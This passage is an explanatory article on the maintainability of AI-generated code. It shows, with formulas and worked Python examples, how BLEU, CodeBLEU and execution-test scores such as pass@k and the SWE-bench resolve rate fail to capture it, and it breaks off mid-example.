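# What BLEU, CodeBLEU and execution tests miss about the maintainability of generated code

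## What maintainability is and how generated code is scored

Maintainability is how easily the next person to work on a program can understand, change, extend and test it. It matters because owners often spend years fixing faults, adding features and moving programs to new machines. According to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies, large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code) now write a large share of new code.

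Researchers mostly score generated code in two ways. Similarity metrics, of which BLEU and CodeBLEU are the best known, measure how closely the code resembles a known good answer. Execution tests run the code and check whether it does what it should. These scores were not designed to measure maintainability, but practitioners care about it a good deal. The industry experts consulted for *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) put maintainability and readability first.

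### The ISO/IEC 25010 definition

Kadam and Sun's group both take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that sets out a model of software quality. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) is an identical edition of the current version. The model divides product quality into nine characteristics, including security, reliability, performance efficiency and maintainability. It defines maintainability as the degree to which "the intended maintainers" can modify a product "with effectiveness and efficiency", whether to correct it, improve it or adapt it to changes in requirements or environment.

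The standard places functional correctness, the ability to give users accurate results, under a different characteristic, functional suitability. It also has a table showing whom each characteristic affects. Eight of the nine affect the primary users, the people who run the program to get something done, while maintainability is marked only under maintenance tasks. Someone buying a book from an online shop can't tell whether the shop's code is well organized, provided the order goes through. Running the code from outside in a test reveals similarly little about how it is organized.

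The standard divides maintainability into five parts. The code that calculates an online shop's delivery charges can illustrate all of them.

- Modularity means that a change to one component has little effect on the others. The shop can switch to a new courier by editing the delivery code alone, without touching the checkout.
- Reusability means that a piece of the product can serve in more than one system. The function that checks postcodes works just as well in the warehouse's own program.
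- Analysability means that a maintainer can judge what an intended change will affect, find the cause of a failure, or locate the parts that need editing. When customers in one region complain of a double charge, a developer can trace the fault to a single function in a few minutes.
- Modifiability means that a maintainer can edit the product without introducing defects or lowering its existing quality. Free delivery on orders over £50 takes one new rule in one place, and every other charge stays as it was.
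- Testability means that someone can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement. A function that takes a weight and a postcode and returns a price is easy to check on its own, whereas one that also reads today's date and the live order database is not.

The parts of maintainability overlap. A note in the standard lists modularity and analysability as influences on modifiability, and a developer who cannot find the relevant code will struggle to edit it safely. The parts can also conflict, since a program split into many small reusable pieces may be harder to follow than one with a few larger pieces. Any single maintainability score therefore depends on a choice about how much each part should count.

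### The cost of future changes

The definition concerns the effort that future changes will require. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft companion standard on measurement, contains two measures that address this directly. One divides the time a modification took by the time the team expected. A change budgeted at four hours and finished in six scores 1.5, and a value below 1 means the work took less time than expected. The other is the share of modifications that the team completed on time without causing an incident or a failure.

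The same draft also contains measures that don't require anyone to change the code. One is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of decision points plus one) stays under a limit that each project sets. Another is the share of modules that follow the project's coding rules. These take much less effort, since anyone can compute them as soon as the code exists, but they describe the code and not the work of changing it. A note in ISO/IEC 25010 allows readers to treat maintainability either as inherent in the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. Much of the disagreement over how to score generated code is about whether the product's inherent quality is a fair stand-in for the maintainers' experience.

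Under either reading, how maintainable code is depends on who will change it. The standard's maintainers include specialist support staff, business staff, operations staff and end users. A dense statistical script may be easy to maintain for an analyst who works with that notation every day, and close to unusable for the web team that inherits it. According to arc42, a project that publishes guidance on software architecture, developers want code that they can understand and change safely, testers want broken behaviour to be easy to spot, and managers want a lower long-term cost of change. It advises teams to name the kinds of change they expect and set a limit for each. In one of its sample requirements, adding a new type of record should take no more than five days and touch no more than three modules. Code that meets that target could still be very awkward to move to another database,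 so maintainability also depends on which changes are expected.

### Repositories, benchmarks and agents

Most software is kept in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. GitHub is the best-known site for hosting repositories. A developer who wants to change the project prepares a patch, which is a set of edits to its files, and usually submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers can then read the patch, comment on it, and accept or reject it.

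Repositories usually contain unit tests too. A unit test is a short program that calls one small piece of the code with a known input and checks the answer. For the delivery charges, a unit test might call the code with a two-kilogram parcel and a particular postcode, and fail unless the price returned is £4.50. Developers rerun the tests after each change, and a test that used to pass but now fails points to something the change broke.

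A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files in a repository, runs commands and produces a patch, much as a developer does. Earlier code models mostly wrote one function in reply to one request. Agents complicate the question of who the intended maintainers are, because the ISO/IEC definition does not require a maintainer to be a person, and code that slows a person down, such as a 600-line function, may not slow an agent down as much.

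A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models on equal terms. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) identifies four components that a code benchmark may have. Each task has a description in ordinary language. It may also have context code, such as the name and inputs of the function to write, as well as unit tests and a reference solution, which is a known good answer usually written by a human programmer. Tasks range from a single statement to a whole program.

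A benchmark's components limit how researchers can score answers. JuICe, a collection of 3,700 Python tasks from programming notebooks, has reference solutions but no tests, so researchers who use it unmodified can only measure how similar an answer is to the reference. If a benchmark has tests but no reference solutions, they can only check whether the answer works.

### From BLEU to SWE-bench

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation. It counts how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also occur in human translations. This gave researchers a quick automatic score to tune their systems against, and *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) credits it with speeding up the whole field. Researchers training models to write code had reason to borrow it, since they tended to think of the task as translation from a description into a programming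 language. By 2020, according to *CodeBLEU*, it was the most popular measure for code as well.

Ren and colleagues argued that BLEU ignores whether code is grammatical or logical, and so favours answers that overlap heavily with the reference but contain serious errors. The strictest alternative, counting only exact copies of the reference, penalises correct answers that are written differently. Lachaux and colleagues had recently proposed running the generated function and the reference on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Ren and colleagues considered this impractical because it needs a separate set-up for each programming language, particular compilers and enough computing power. Their own metric, CodeBLEU, still compares code with a reference. It keeps BLEU and adds credit for matching keywords, grammatical structure and the flow of values between variables.

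Within a year the field had moved from measuring similarity to running tests. In July 2021 Chen and colleagues released Codex, the model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, along with HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 small Python tasks written by domain experts, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated answers passes all the tests. In figures that Paul and colleagues collected, the largest version of Codex scored 72.31% with 100 attempts per task. Pass@k can handle correct programs that share few words with each other, which were a persistent problem for the similarity metrics. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pass@k as the de facto standard for code generation benchmarks.

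SWE-bench followed in 2023 and moved the tasks from single functions to real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task pairs an issue, a written report of a fault or a request, from one of 12 open-source Python repositories with the pull request that resolved it. A model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds only if it passes all the tests, both those that check the fix and those that check that nothing else broke. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the model's patch succeeds.

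In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Kadam reports that the top score on this set was 97.00% on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped publishing its own results on it that February, partly because the answers had appeared in models' training data. Kadam argues that once nearly every model passes, the tests can no longer show which model's code is better. Since 2025 a few benchmarks, including SlopCodeBench and MaintainBench, have measured maintainability itself, but counting passes is still common. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of systems in which several AI agents write code together, lists five evaluation metrics. Five studies used pass@k, and each of the other four metrics, including the only code-quality score, appeared in a single study.

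Surveys disagree on how to classify BLEU and CodeBLEU. Paul and colleagues list closeness to a reference solution under correctness, as an alternative to passing tests. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists BLEU and pass@k as the two common metrics for generation tasks, but calls BLEU's validity for code "debatable". By contrast, *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) presents similarity metrics as a way to assess the readability and maintainability that execution tests miss, while also describing BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in research on code generation.

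BLEU and CodeBLEU measure resemblance to a reference solution and never run the code, so they cannot establish that an answer works. A near-copy with one wrong variable can score well, while a correct answer that takes a different approach can score badly. They also don't measure how easy the code is to maintain. Code that resembles a clean reference may be somewhat cleaner as a result, but code that resembles a messy one also scores well.

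### Two questions for any score

One way to test whether a score measures maintainability is to make a program harder to change without altering its behaviour, then see whether the score falls. For example, a tester could take a working program, replace its descriptive names with single letters, paste the same block into four places instead of calling a shared function, and fold three short functions into one long one. The outputs would stay the same, but hardly any developer would want to maintain the result. If the score does not move, it does not detect that kind of damage. The reverse is also worth checking, because a score that drops after a harmless edit is responding to something other than maintainability. These tests need only pairs of programs and an afternoon's work.

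The other question is whether the score predicts how much effort later changes take, or whether they succeed. This is harder to answer because someone has to make those changes. A researcher can give a person or a coding agent a follow-on change, a task that must build on code from an earlier one, and record the time and the outcome, much as the ISO/IEC draft suggests. The results will vary with the changes the researcher picks and with who makes them, and a finding about experienced developers may not hold for agents.

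A score can be useful for one question and not for the other. A count of style violations will rise when someone wrecks the names and spacing, but it may not predict whether the next feature takes a day or a week. Conversely, if the models that pass the most tests also tended to write code that is easier to extend, test results would predict later effort across models but wouldn't help a team choose between two solutions that both pass.

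## How BLEU and CodeBLEU score code

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists 13 code-generation projects from 2016 to 2022, ten of which used BLEU. Some authors still offer similarity scores as evidence of code quality, so it matters what raises or lowers the scores.

### BLEU

BLEU measures what share of the n-grams in the generated code (the candidate) also occur in a reference solution. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a token is one unit of code, such as a name, keyword, bracket or operator. The line `total = 0` contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram.

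A plain share would be easy to cheat. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe two safeguards. One is clipping: an n-gram in the candidate can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains `return` once and the candidate is `return return return`, one token matches and two don't. For each length n this gives a precision:

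pₙ = clipped n-gram matches ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

The other safeguard is the brevity penalty. Without it, a candidate consisting of the single token `return` would have a perfect precision of 1. If c is the candidate's length and r the reference's, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

so a candidate half as long as the reference keeps only about 37% of its score. The standard version uses runs of one to four tokens with equal weight:

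BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Most authors multiply the result by 100. Because the formula multiplies the four precisions together, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe a seven-token reference and a candidate that gets only the fourth token wrong. Every run of four tokens includes the fourth, so BLEU is zero. Some versions add a small correction to avoid this. The original method adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so BLEU for a test set is not the average of its programs' scores.

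### CodeBLEU's four parts

Ren and colleagues thought that code differs from ordinary language in ways BLEU cannot register. Programming languages have few keywords, and these matter more than other words. Code has a tree structure, and each instruction has one fixed meaning. CodeBLEU is therefore a weighted sum of BLEU and three added parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword-weighted match + γ × syntax-tree match + δ × data-flow match

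The keyword-weighted match is a single-token precision like p₁, with the same clipping and brevity penalty, except that each keyword counts five times as much as any other token. Writing `float` where the reference has `int` therefore lowers the score more than choosing a different variable name.

For the syntax-tree match, a parser turns each program into a tree. For example, a function may contain a loop, which contains an assignment, and so on down to the leaves, which hold the names of functions and variables. The method removes the leaves, lists all the remaining sub-trees, and divides the number that match by the number in the reference. Ren and colleagues removed the leaves because they wanted to compare structure and held that "the naming is not important".

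CodeBLEU's data-flow match compares where each variable gets its value, because two programs can have the same syntax tree and do different things. In one example from the CodeBLEU paper, a function computes the mean of an array, and the candidate returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. The candidate's answer is wrong, but its BLEU score is 95.47 and its tree match is 100. Its data flow differs from the reference's because the returned value comes from a different variable. Before comparing, the method renames every variable `var_0`, `var_1` and so on in order of appearance. The score is the number of matching data-flow items divided by the number in the reference.

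The paper's worked examples give each part a weight of 0.25. Ren and colleagues then tried seven combinations and recommended 0.1 for BLEU, 0.1 for the keyword-weighted match, and 0.4 each for the syntax-tree and data-flow matches. Under the recommended weights, 80% of the score comes from two parts that are unaffected by the names in the code.

In the CodeBLEU paper's second worked example, the candidate is identical to the reference except that one local variable is named `c` instead of `d`. The text gives a BLEU score of 75.71 and a CodeBLEU score of 88.04, while the figure caption gives 68.14 and 83.97 for the same example. CodeBLEU is well above BLEU in both pairs, and the paper argues that a human expert would give the candidate full marks. Full marks are right for correctness, and `c` is no worse a name than `d`, but the same arithmetic applies when a candidate replaces `delivery_charge`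 with `d`, which makes the code harder to read.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference adds up a list of prices like this:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total
```

Candidate 1 copies it and replaces every name with a single letter:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        b = b + c
    return b
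```

Candidate 2 keeps the names and uses Python's built-in function for adding up a list:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

All three behave identically on a list of numbers. Most developers would rather inherit candidate 2, which they can read at a glance.

The reference and candidate 1 have 21 tokens each, not counting line breaks and indentation. Twelve of candidate 1's single tokens match: the keywords, brackets, colons and operators, and the 0. It also matches 3 of 20 pairs and 1 of 19 triples, but none of its 18 runs of four, so its BLEU is zero. Candidate 2 matches 8 of its 11 single tokens, 5 of 10 pairs, 4 of 9 triples and 3 of 8 runs of four, which gives a combined precision of 0.496. Multiplying this by the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 21/11) or 0.403, gives a BLEU of 0.200.

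In the keyword-weighted match, candidate 1 gets 28 of 37 possible points, from four matching keywords worth five points each and eight other matches worth one point each. Candidate 2 gets 16 of 19, but the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.339.

The reference's tree has twelve sub-trees: the file, the function, its parameter list, its body, two for the first assignment, the loop, the loop's body, two for the second assignment, the addition, and the return. Candidate 1 matches all twelve. Candidate 2 matches only the parameter list, because its body has a different shape, which also changes the function and file sub-trees that contain it. Variables appear eight times in the reference, giving eight data-flow items. Candidate 1 matches all of them and candidate 2 matches two.

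| Score (0 to 100) | Candidate 1 (single letters) | Candidate 2 (`sum`) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Keyword-weighted match | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| Syntax-tree match | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Data-flow match | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 68.9 | 21.8 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 87.6 | 18.7 |

CodeBLEU implementations may correct for zeros or parse the code slightly differently, so their scores could differ from these, but not by enough to close the gap. Candidate 2 scores lower because it is short and has a different structure, and both traits make it easier to maintain.

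BLEU on its own ranks candidate 2 higher, but for a poor reason. It penalizes any name that isn't in the reference by the same amount, whether the name is good or bad. If candidate 1 had used the good names `add_up`, `costs`, `subtotal` and `cost`, its BLEU score would still be zero, because none of them occur in the reference.

Even that lead depends on whether the benchmark supplies any names. HumanEval and similar benchmarks supply the function's name and inputs, so a candidate has to keep them. If candidate 1 keeps `total_price` and `prices` and uses letters for only the other two variables, its BLEU rises to 36.1, above candidate 2's 20.0, and its CodeBLEU with equal weights rises to 80.0.

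Duplicated code also lowers CodeBLEU only slightly. Suppose a model copies the reference word for word and then pastes a second copy underneath, called `total_price_2`. BLEU drops to 48.1, because half the tokens now go unmatched. CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow matches divide by the number of items in the reference, so surplus code hardly affects them. Eleven of the twelve sub-trees still match, as do all the data-flow items, and CodeBLEU with the recommended weights is 86.5. *Precision or Peril* (Melin, Torek and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which CodeLlama 7B, a small model, solved a HumanEval task correctly and then kept writing numbered near-copies of the function until it reached its length limit.

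### The validation of CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues compared CodeBLEU with human ratings on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. For each task, they calculated the metrics for three or four systems on 500 test samples. Ten people who knew Java and C# rated the systems' outputs on 50 samples, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers computed Pearson's r between the metric scores and the ratings, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

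CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.977 for writing code, 0.970 for translation and 0.979 for bug fixing. BLEU's was 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923. These high correlations come from very few points. The paper lists each system's average score and average rating. Correlating the four pairs of averages for writing code gives the reported 0.977, and the three pairs for bug fixing give the reported 0.979.

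With so few points, high correlations can easily arise by chance. Two unrelated sets of three numbers drawn from a bell curve would have a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.979 about 13% of the time. With four numbers, the chance of reaching 0.977 is about 2%, so the result for writing code is probably not luck. But the difference between BLEU's 0.967 and CodeBLEU's 0.977 is no reason to prefer CodeBLEU. BLEU, CodeBLEU and the share of exact copies all ranked the systems in the same order as the human raters on all three tasks. CodeBLEU's only advantage was that its scores lay closer to a straight line when plotted against the human ratings, and on bug fixing the share of exact copies did better still, at 0.999.

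The recommended weights are based on the same few averages. Ren and colleagues chose the weights by looking at the three correlations, without separate data to confirm the choice. Replacing equal weights with the recommended ones raised the correlations to 0.981, 0.975 and 0.980.

The averages also show that an absolute score means little. Raters gave the best bug-fixing system 2.022 out of 5, although it had a BLEU of 92.80 and a CodeBLEU of 83.85. They gave the best system for writing code 3.125, although its BLEU was 26.45 and its CodeBLEU 30.96. A bug fix usually changes a few tokens in a long function, so code that still has the bug is close to the reference.

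BLEU's own validation for translation had a similar weakness. Papineni and colleagues reported correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with two groups of judges for Chinese to English, but two of the five "systems" were human translators. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), a re-examination of machine translation metrics, found that Pearson's r is unstable when there are few systems, and that one or two outliers can produce a high correlation even if the metric and the judges don't agree on any of the rest. The human translators could easily have been such outliers among 2002-era machines. The CodeBLEU study also included human programmers as one of its four translation systems.

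### From system averages to single programs

A correlation between averages shows only whether models that score higher over a large test set also tend to get higher ratings from people. Averaging hides most of a metric's mistakes. If its errors on single programs are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the error of an average over 500 programs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A metric can therefore be nearly useless on any one program and still rank models correctly, provided the models differ enough. The four systems that wrote Java from descriptions ranged from a basic neural network to CodeGPT, a model already trained on a large body of code, and the gaps between them were wide.

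A developer choosing between two working solutions to the same task needs an item-level comparison, meaning one between individual programs. So does anyone who wants to know whether a particular pull request will be hard to maintain.

In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) compared metric scores with human grades for individual answers. They used grades that Evtikhiev and Sokolov had collected for five models' answers to CoNaLa, a benchmark of short Python tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. They measured agreement in three ways, including Kendall's tau, which is calculated from pairs of answers to the same question. It is the number of pairs that the metric and the graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

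| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r | Spearman's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.350 | 0.539 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.604 | 0.543 |
| ChrF | 0.470 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.674 | 0.662 |

CodeBLEU does worse than BLEU on all three measures. Its tau of 0.350 means that it ranked about two-thirds of pairs in the same order as the graders, compared with half by chance. ChrF, which does better, compares runs of one to six characters, so `price` and `prices` get partial credit. CodeBERTScore, the metric that Zhou's group proposed, uses a neural network trained on code to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The score depends on how closely the two programs' tokens match by these numbers, so it can match `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`, which have almost no text in common.

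These correlations are probably too low for all four metrics because the grades are noisy. Each answer had about 4.5 grades on average, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov had declined to compare metrics on single programs for that reason, citing advice that it takes at least 15 grades. But the noise lowers BLEU's correlation as well as CodeBLEU's, so it doesn't explain why CodeBLEU, the metric designed for code, came out behind.

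Zhou and colleagues also compared the metrics with test results on HumanEval, in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. CodeBLEU's tau ranged from 0.175 in C++ to 0.496 in Java. It was higher than BLEU's in three of the four languages, but BLEU had the higher Spearman's rank correlation in all four, so neither metric clearly tracks test results better. In one of the paper's examples, the reference finds the position of an item in a list. One candidate does the same with a different style of loop, and the other only reports whether the item is in the list. The wrong candidate gets the higher BLEU score because it shares more of the reference's wording.

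According to Paul and colleagues, Kulal and others found in 2019 that BLEU fails to measure functional correctness, and Hendrycks and others found in 2021 that BLEU scores and correctness were inversely correlated. Kulal's group judged generated code by running tests instead.

### How large a difference has to be

Before execution tests became the main measure, researchers often claimed progress based on a gain of one or two BLEU points. Evtikhiev and Sokolov wanted to know how far apart two models' scores must be before people would agree that one model is better. They compared six metrics on two Python benchmarks, CoNaLa and Hearthstone. Most CoNaLa answers are a single line, while each Hearthstone task is to write a class describing a card from the game of that name.

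Developers graded the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing where they came from. Four graded Hearthstone, and either 12 (according to the paper's introduction) or 16 (according to its methods section) graded CoNaLa. Only five real models were available for CoNaLa and two for Hearthstone, so the researchers created more by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's answers with higher- or lower-graded ones. This gave them 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone, including the real ones, and they compared every pair.

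On CoNaLa, no metric reliably matched the graders' judgment when two models were less than five points apart. On Hearthstone the threshold was two points. Across all pairs of CoNaLa models, ChrF disagreed with the graders 8.5% of the time, CodeBLEU 16.5% and BLEU 18.0%. On Hearthstone the rates were 28.3% for ChrF, 62.5% for CodeBLEU and 45.1% for BLEU. In most of CodeBLEU's disagreements, the graders found a significant difference between two models but the CodeBLEU scores did not differ significantly. Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommended ChrF over BLEU and CodeBLEU, but said that none of the six metrics was good enough.

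Three versions of a system called tranX scored 33.0, 34.1 and 34.3 on CodeBLEU, a statistical tie, but their scores from human graders, converted to the same 0 to 100 scale, were 26.7, 35.2 and 40.1. The weakest model had a CodeBLEU of 31.0 and a human score of 8.7.

The study is limited because its 29 models are based on only two real ones, and the researchers built the artificial ones using the same grades they then used to judge the metrics. CoNaLa's answers are one line long, which leaves CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow parts very little to compare. CodeBLEU should have been better suited to Hearthstone's longer classes, but it did worse on them.

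The grading scale also did not cover maintainability. A grade of 0 meant that the answer was irrelevant, 3 that it needed slight changes, and 4 that it solved the problem. Both candidates in the price example would get a 4. The graders judged how much the code helped with the task at hand, and Ren's raters judged whether it was generally good or bad. Nobody asked either group how hard the code would be to change six months later, so even a metric that matched their judgments perfectly would be a very poor measure of maintainability.

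### CodeBLEU beside maintainability measures

A more direct check would compare similarity scores with some measure of maintainability. Melin and colleagues come close to this. They had four small open models write solutions to two sets of Python tasks, HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus. They reported both CodeBLEU scores and the number of maintainability issues found by SonarQube, a static analysis tool that flags code smells (patterns thought to signal design problems). They didn't calculate a correlation between the two.

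| Model | CodeBLEU, HumanEval Plus | Issues | CodeBLEU, MBPP Plus | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.263 | 7 | 0.245 | 14 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.253 | 18 | 0.245 | 39 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.191 | 76 | 0.260 | 195 |
| WizardCoder 3B | 0.185 | 45 | 0.236 | 37 |

The two models with the higher CodeBLEU had far fewer issues on HumanEval Plus, but on MBPP Plus the model with the highest CodeBLEU had by far the most. Four models provide as little evidence here as they did for Ren's group, and warnings about unused variables make up 160 of StarCoder2's 195 issues on MBPP Plus. The best pass rate in any of these eight runs was 25%, so we can learn little from the comparison about programs that someone might keep.

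Melin's group also tested compressed versions of the models, which store their internal numbers at lower precision. For Mistral, CodeBLEU was higher for the version that passed fewer tasks. The 4-bit version passed 42.36% of the MBPP Plus tasks with a CodeBLEU of 0.212, while the uncompressed version passed none with a CodeBLEU of 0.245. A pass rate of exactly zero may point to a fault in the run, such as the missing import statements that the researchers found in Mistral's code. Even then, a quality score should be lower for the faulty run.

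Any link between CodeBLEU and maintainability also depends on how maintainable the references are. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells increase with task complexity in both human-written reference solutions and models' answers, though more slowly in the human solutions. *code_transformed* (2025) compared human code with that of several models and found that the human code had the lowest maintainability score in C and C++ and the second-lowest in Python. Those scores come from static analysis and have their own problems, but they give reason to doubt that code is maintainable just because it resembles human code.

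### The case for similarity scores

The main advantage of similarity scores is that they need no tests. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that every new language or type of task needs its own carefully written test suite, while a similarity score needs only reference solutions, which often exist already. Zhou and colleagues note that running generated code is also a security risk, so researchers have to isolate it.

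Tests also don't distinguish between programs that fail all of them. Asked to remove the empty values from a dictionary, one model might write an expression that is correct except for an extra bracket, and another might return a plain list of the values. Both fail, but a developer could fix the first in seconds. A score that gives credit for nearly correct code is useful for comparing weak models, and the strongest models of 2022 often produced such code too. Paul and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot which found that users' productivity gains depended more on whether a suggestion was a useful starting point than on whether it was correct.

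Overlap with the reference might also be a sign of maintainability. In a benchmark built from real projects, the reference is often a patch that the maintainers accepted and that follows their conventions. Suppose the online shop's code already has a function that finds the delivery region for a postcode, and the maintainers' patch calls it. A generated patch that calls the same function will share its name and some of the tokens around it, while one that adds a new lookup won't, and will leave the shop with two lookups to keep consistent.

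BLEU and ChrF scores would reflect some of that difference. CodeBLEU scores with the recommended weights would reflect less of it, because the tree match ignores all names, including the function's. The usefulness of this signal is unknown because none of the validation studies above tested it. A researcher could test it fairly easily by scoring generated patches that pass their tests against the accepted patches, then checking whether maintainers request fewer changes to the higher-scoring ones.

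## What execution tests measure

Execution tests check the results of running code, regardless of how it is written. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced HumanEval, argues for them mainly because developers already judge code this way, since new code usually has to pass unit tests before it joins a project. But developers also have other requirements, and maintainers sometimes reject patches that pass every test.

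### Scoring with pass@k

In a HumanEval task, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. One task is to sum the odd numbers that sit in even positions in a list. The researchers collect many answers from the model, called samples, and run each one in an isolated environment called a sandbox. A sample counts as correct only if it passes every test for the task.

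A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers could estimate it by drawing exactly k samples per task and counting the tasks with a success, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task and used them all. If n is the number of samples and c is the number that pass, the estimate for one task is

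pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples in which every sample fails. Averaging the estimates over all tasks gives the benchmark score.

Suppose a model writes ten samples for a task and three of them pass. Seven of the ten fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7 ÷ 10, or 0.30. There are 252 possible groups of five samples, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or about 0.92.

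Chen and colleagues showed that calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 from the observed success rate of 0.3 gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. The observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and an overestimate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The formula avoids this bias because every group of k samples is a fair set of k attempts, so the average over all groups is unbiased.

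Codex scores 28.8% with one sample per task and above 70% with 100. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to letting someone who knows the tests pick the best of the k samples, where "best" means only that the sample passes. Each correct sample adds one to c, the number of correct samples for a task, whether its code is tidy or tangled. Two models with the same c on every task therefore get the same score, even if one model's correct samples are all tidy and the other's are all tangled.

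Some benchmarks also report the average share of tests that each answer passes, which Paul and colleagues call the test pass rate. This rate gives partial credit to code that nearly works, but it still depends only on the results the code produces.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's authors wrote their own tests. SWE-bench takes its tests from the projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *SWE-bench* that they began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the repository twice, once without the rest of the pull request and once with it. This sorts the tests into two sets:

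- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check whether a patch solves the problem. Jimenez and colleagues dropped every candidate without at least one, which left 2,294 tasks.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on both, so they check whether a patch breaks something that used to work. The median task has 51 of them.

Suppose an online shop charges customers in one region twice for delivery. A fail-to-pass test would check that an order from that region now has a single delivery charge, and the pass-to-pass tests would check that every other region still pays the right price. An agent's patch has to pass both sets to count towards the resolve rate. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, a 2026 study that uses the official grading service, counts a partial fix as a failure, just like a patch that breaks something or no patch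 at all.

Execution tests offer limited protection against breakage. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that the benchmark only runs tests from the files that the original pull request edited. They cite a study by Wang and others in which running the project's whole test suite showed that some generated patches had broken other things.

The tasks Jimenez's group chose also leave little room for good or bad design. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which are meant to improve a program's structure. Annotators expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. For tasks rated at under 15 minutes, the original fix changed five lines on average.

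Pure refactoring doesn't change a program's behaviour, so tests give the same results before and after it. This makes it almost impossible to include in a benchmark that requires fail-to-pass tests. The few tasks labelled as refactorings must change something that a test can detect. An agent that tidies the surrounding code while fixing a bug gets no credit for it and runs a small risk of failing a pass-to-pass test.

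In the SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues examined 11 patches written by Claude 2 and their own model, SWE-Llama. The models tended to solve the exact problem with little regard for the project's style, and they made little use of the repository's existing code. Many of the human patches also improved the structure of the surrounding code in ways that could prevent future problems. Eleven patches from 2023 models don't show how agents write code now, but the resolve rate still gives no credit for such improvements. The paper acknowledges that execution tests alone are insufficient, partly because generated code is often less readable than human code.

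### Programs that behave alike

If two programs return the same result for every input, a test that runs them and checks the result will either pass both or fail both. Any score calculated from such tests, including pass@k and the resolve rate, is therefore the same for both. The programs can still be organized very differently, which affects how easy they are to change.

The online shop offers free delivery on orders over £50 and otherwise charges £4.50. Here is one way to write the code that works out totals, with the delivery rule in a single shared function:

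```python
def delivery_charge(subtotal):
    return 0 if subtotal > 50 else 4.50

def basket_total(subtotal):
    return subtotal + delivery_charge(subtotal)

def invoice_total(subtotal, discount):
    return subtotal - discount + delivery_charge(subtotal)

def gift_total(subtotal, wrapping):
    return subtotal + wrapping + delivery_charge(subtotal)
```

Here is another, with the rule copied into each function:

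```python
def basket_total(subtotal):
    return subtotal + (0 if subtotal > 50 else 4.50)

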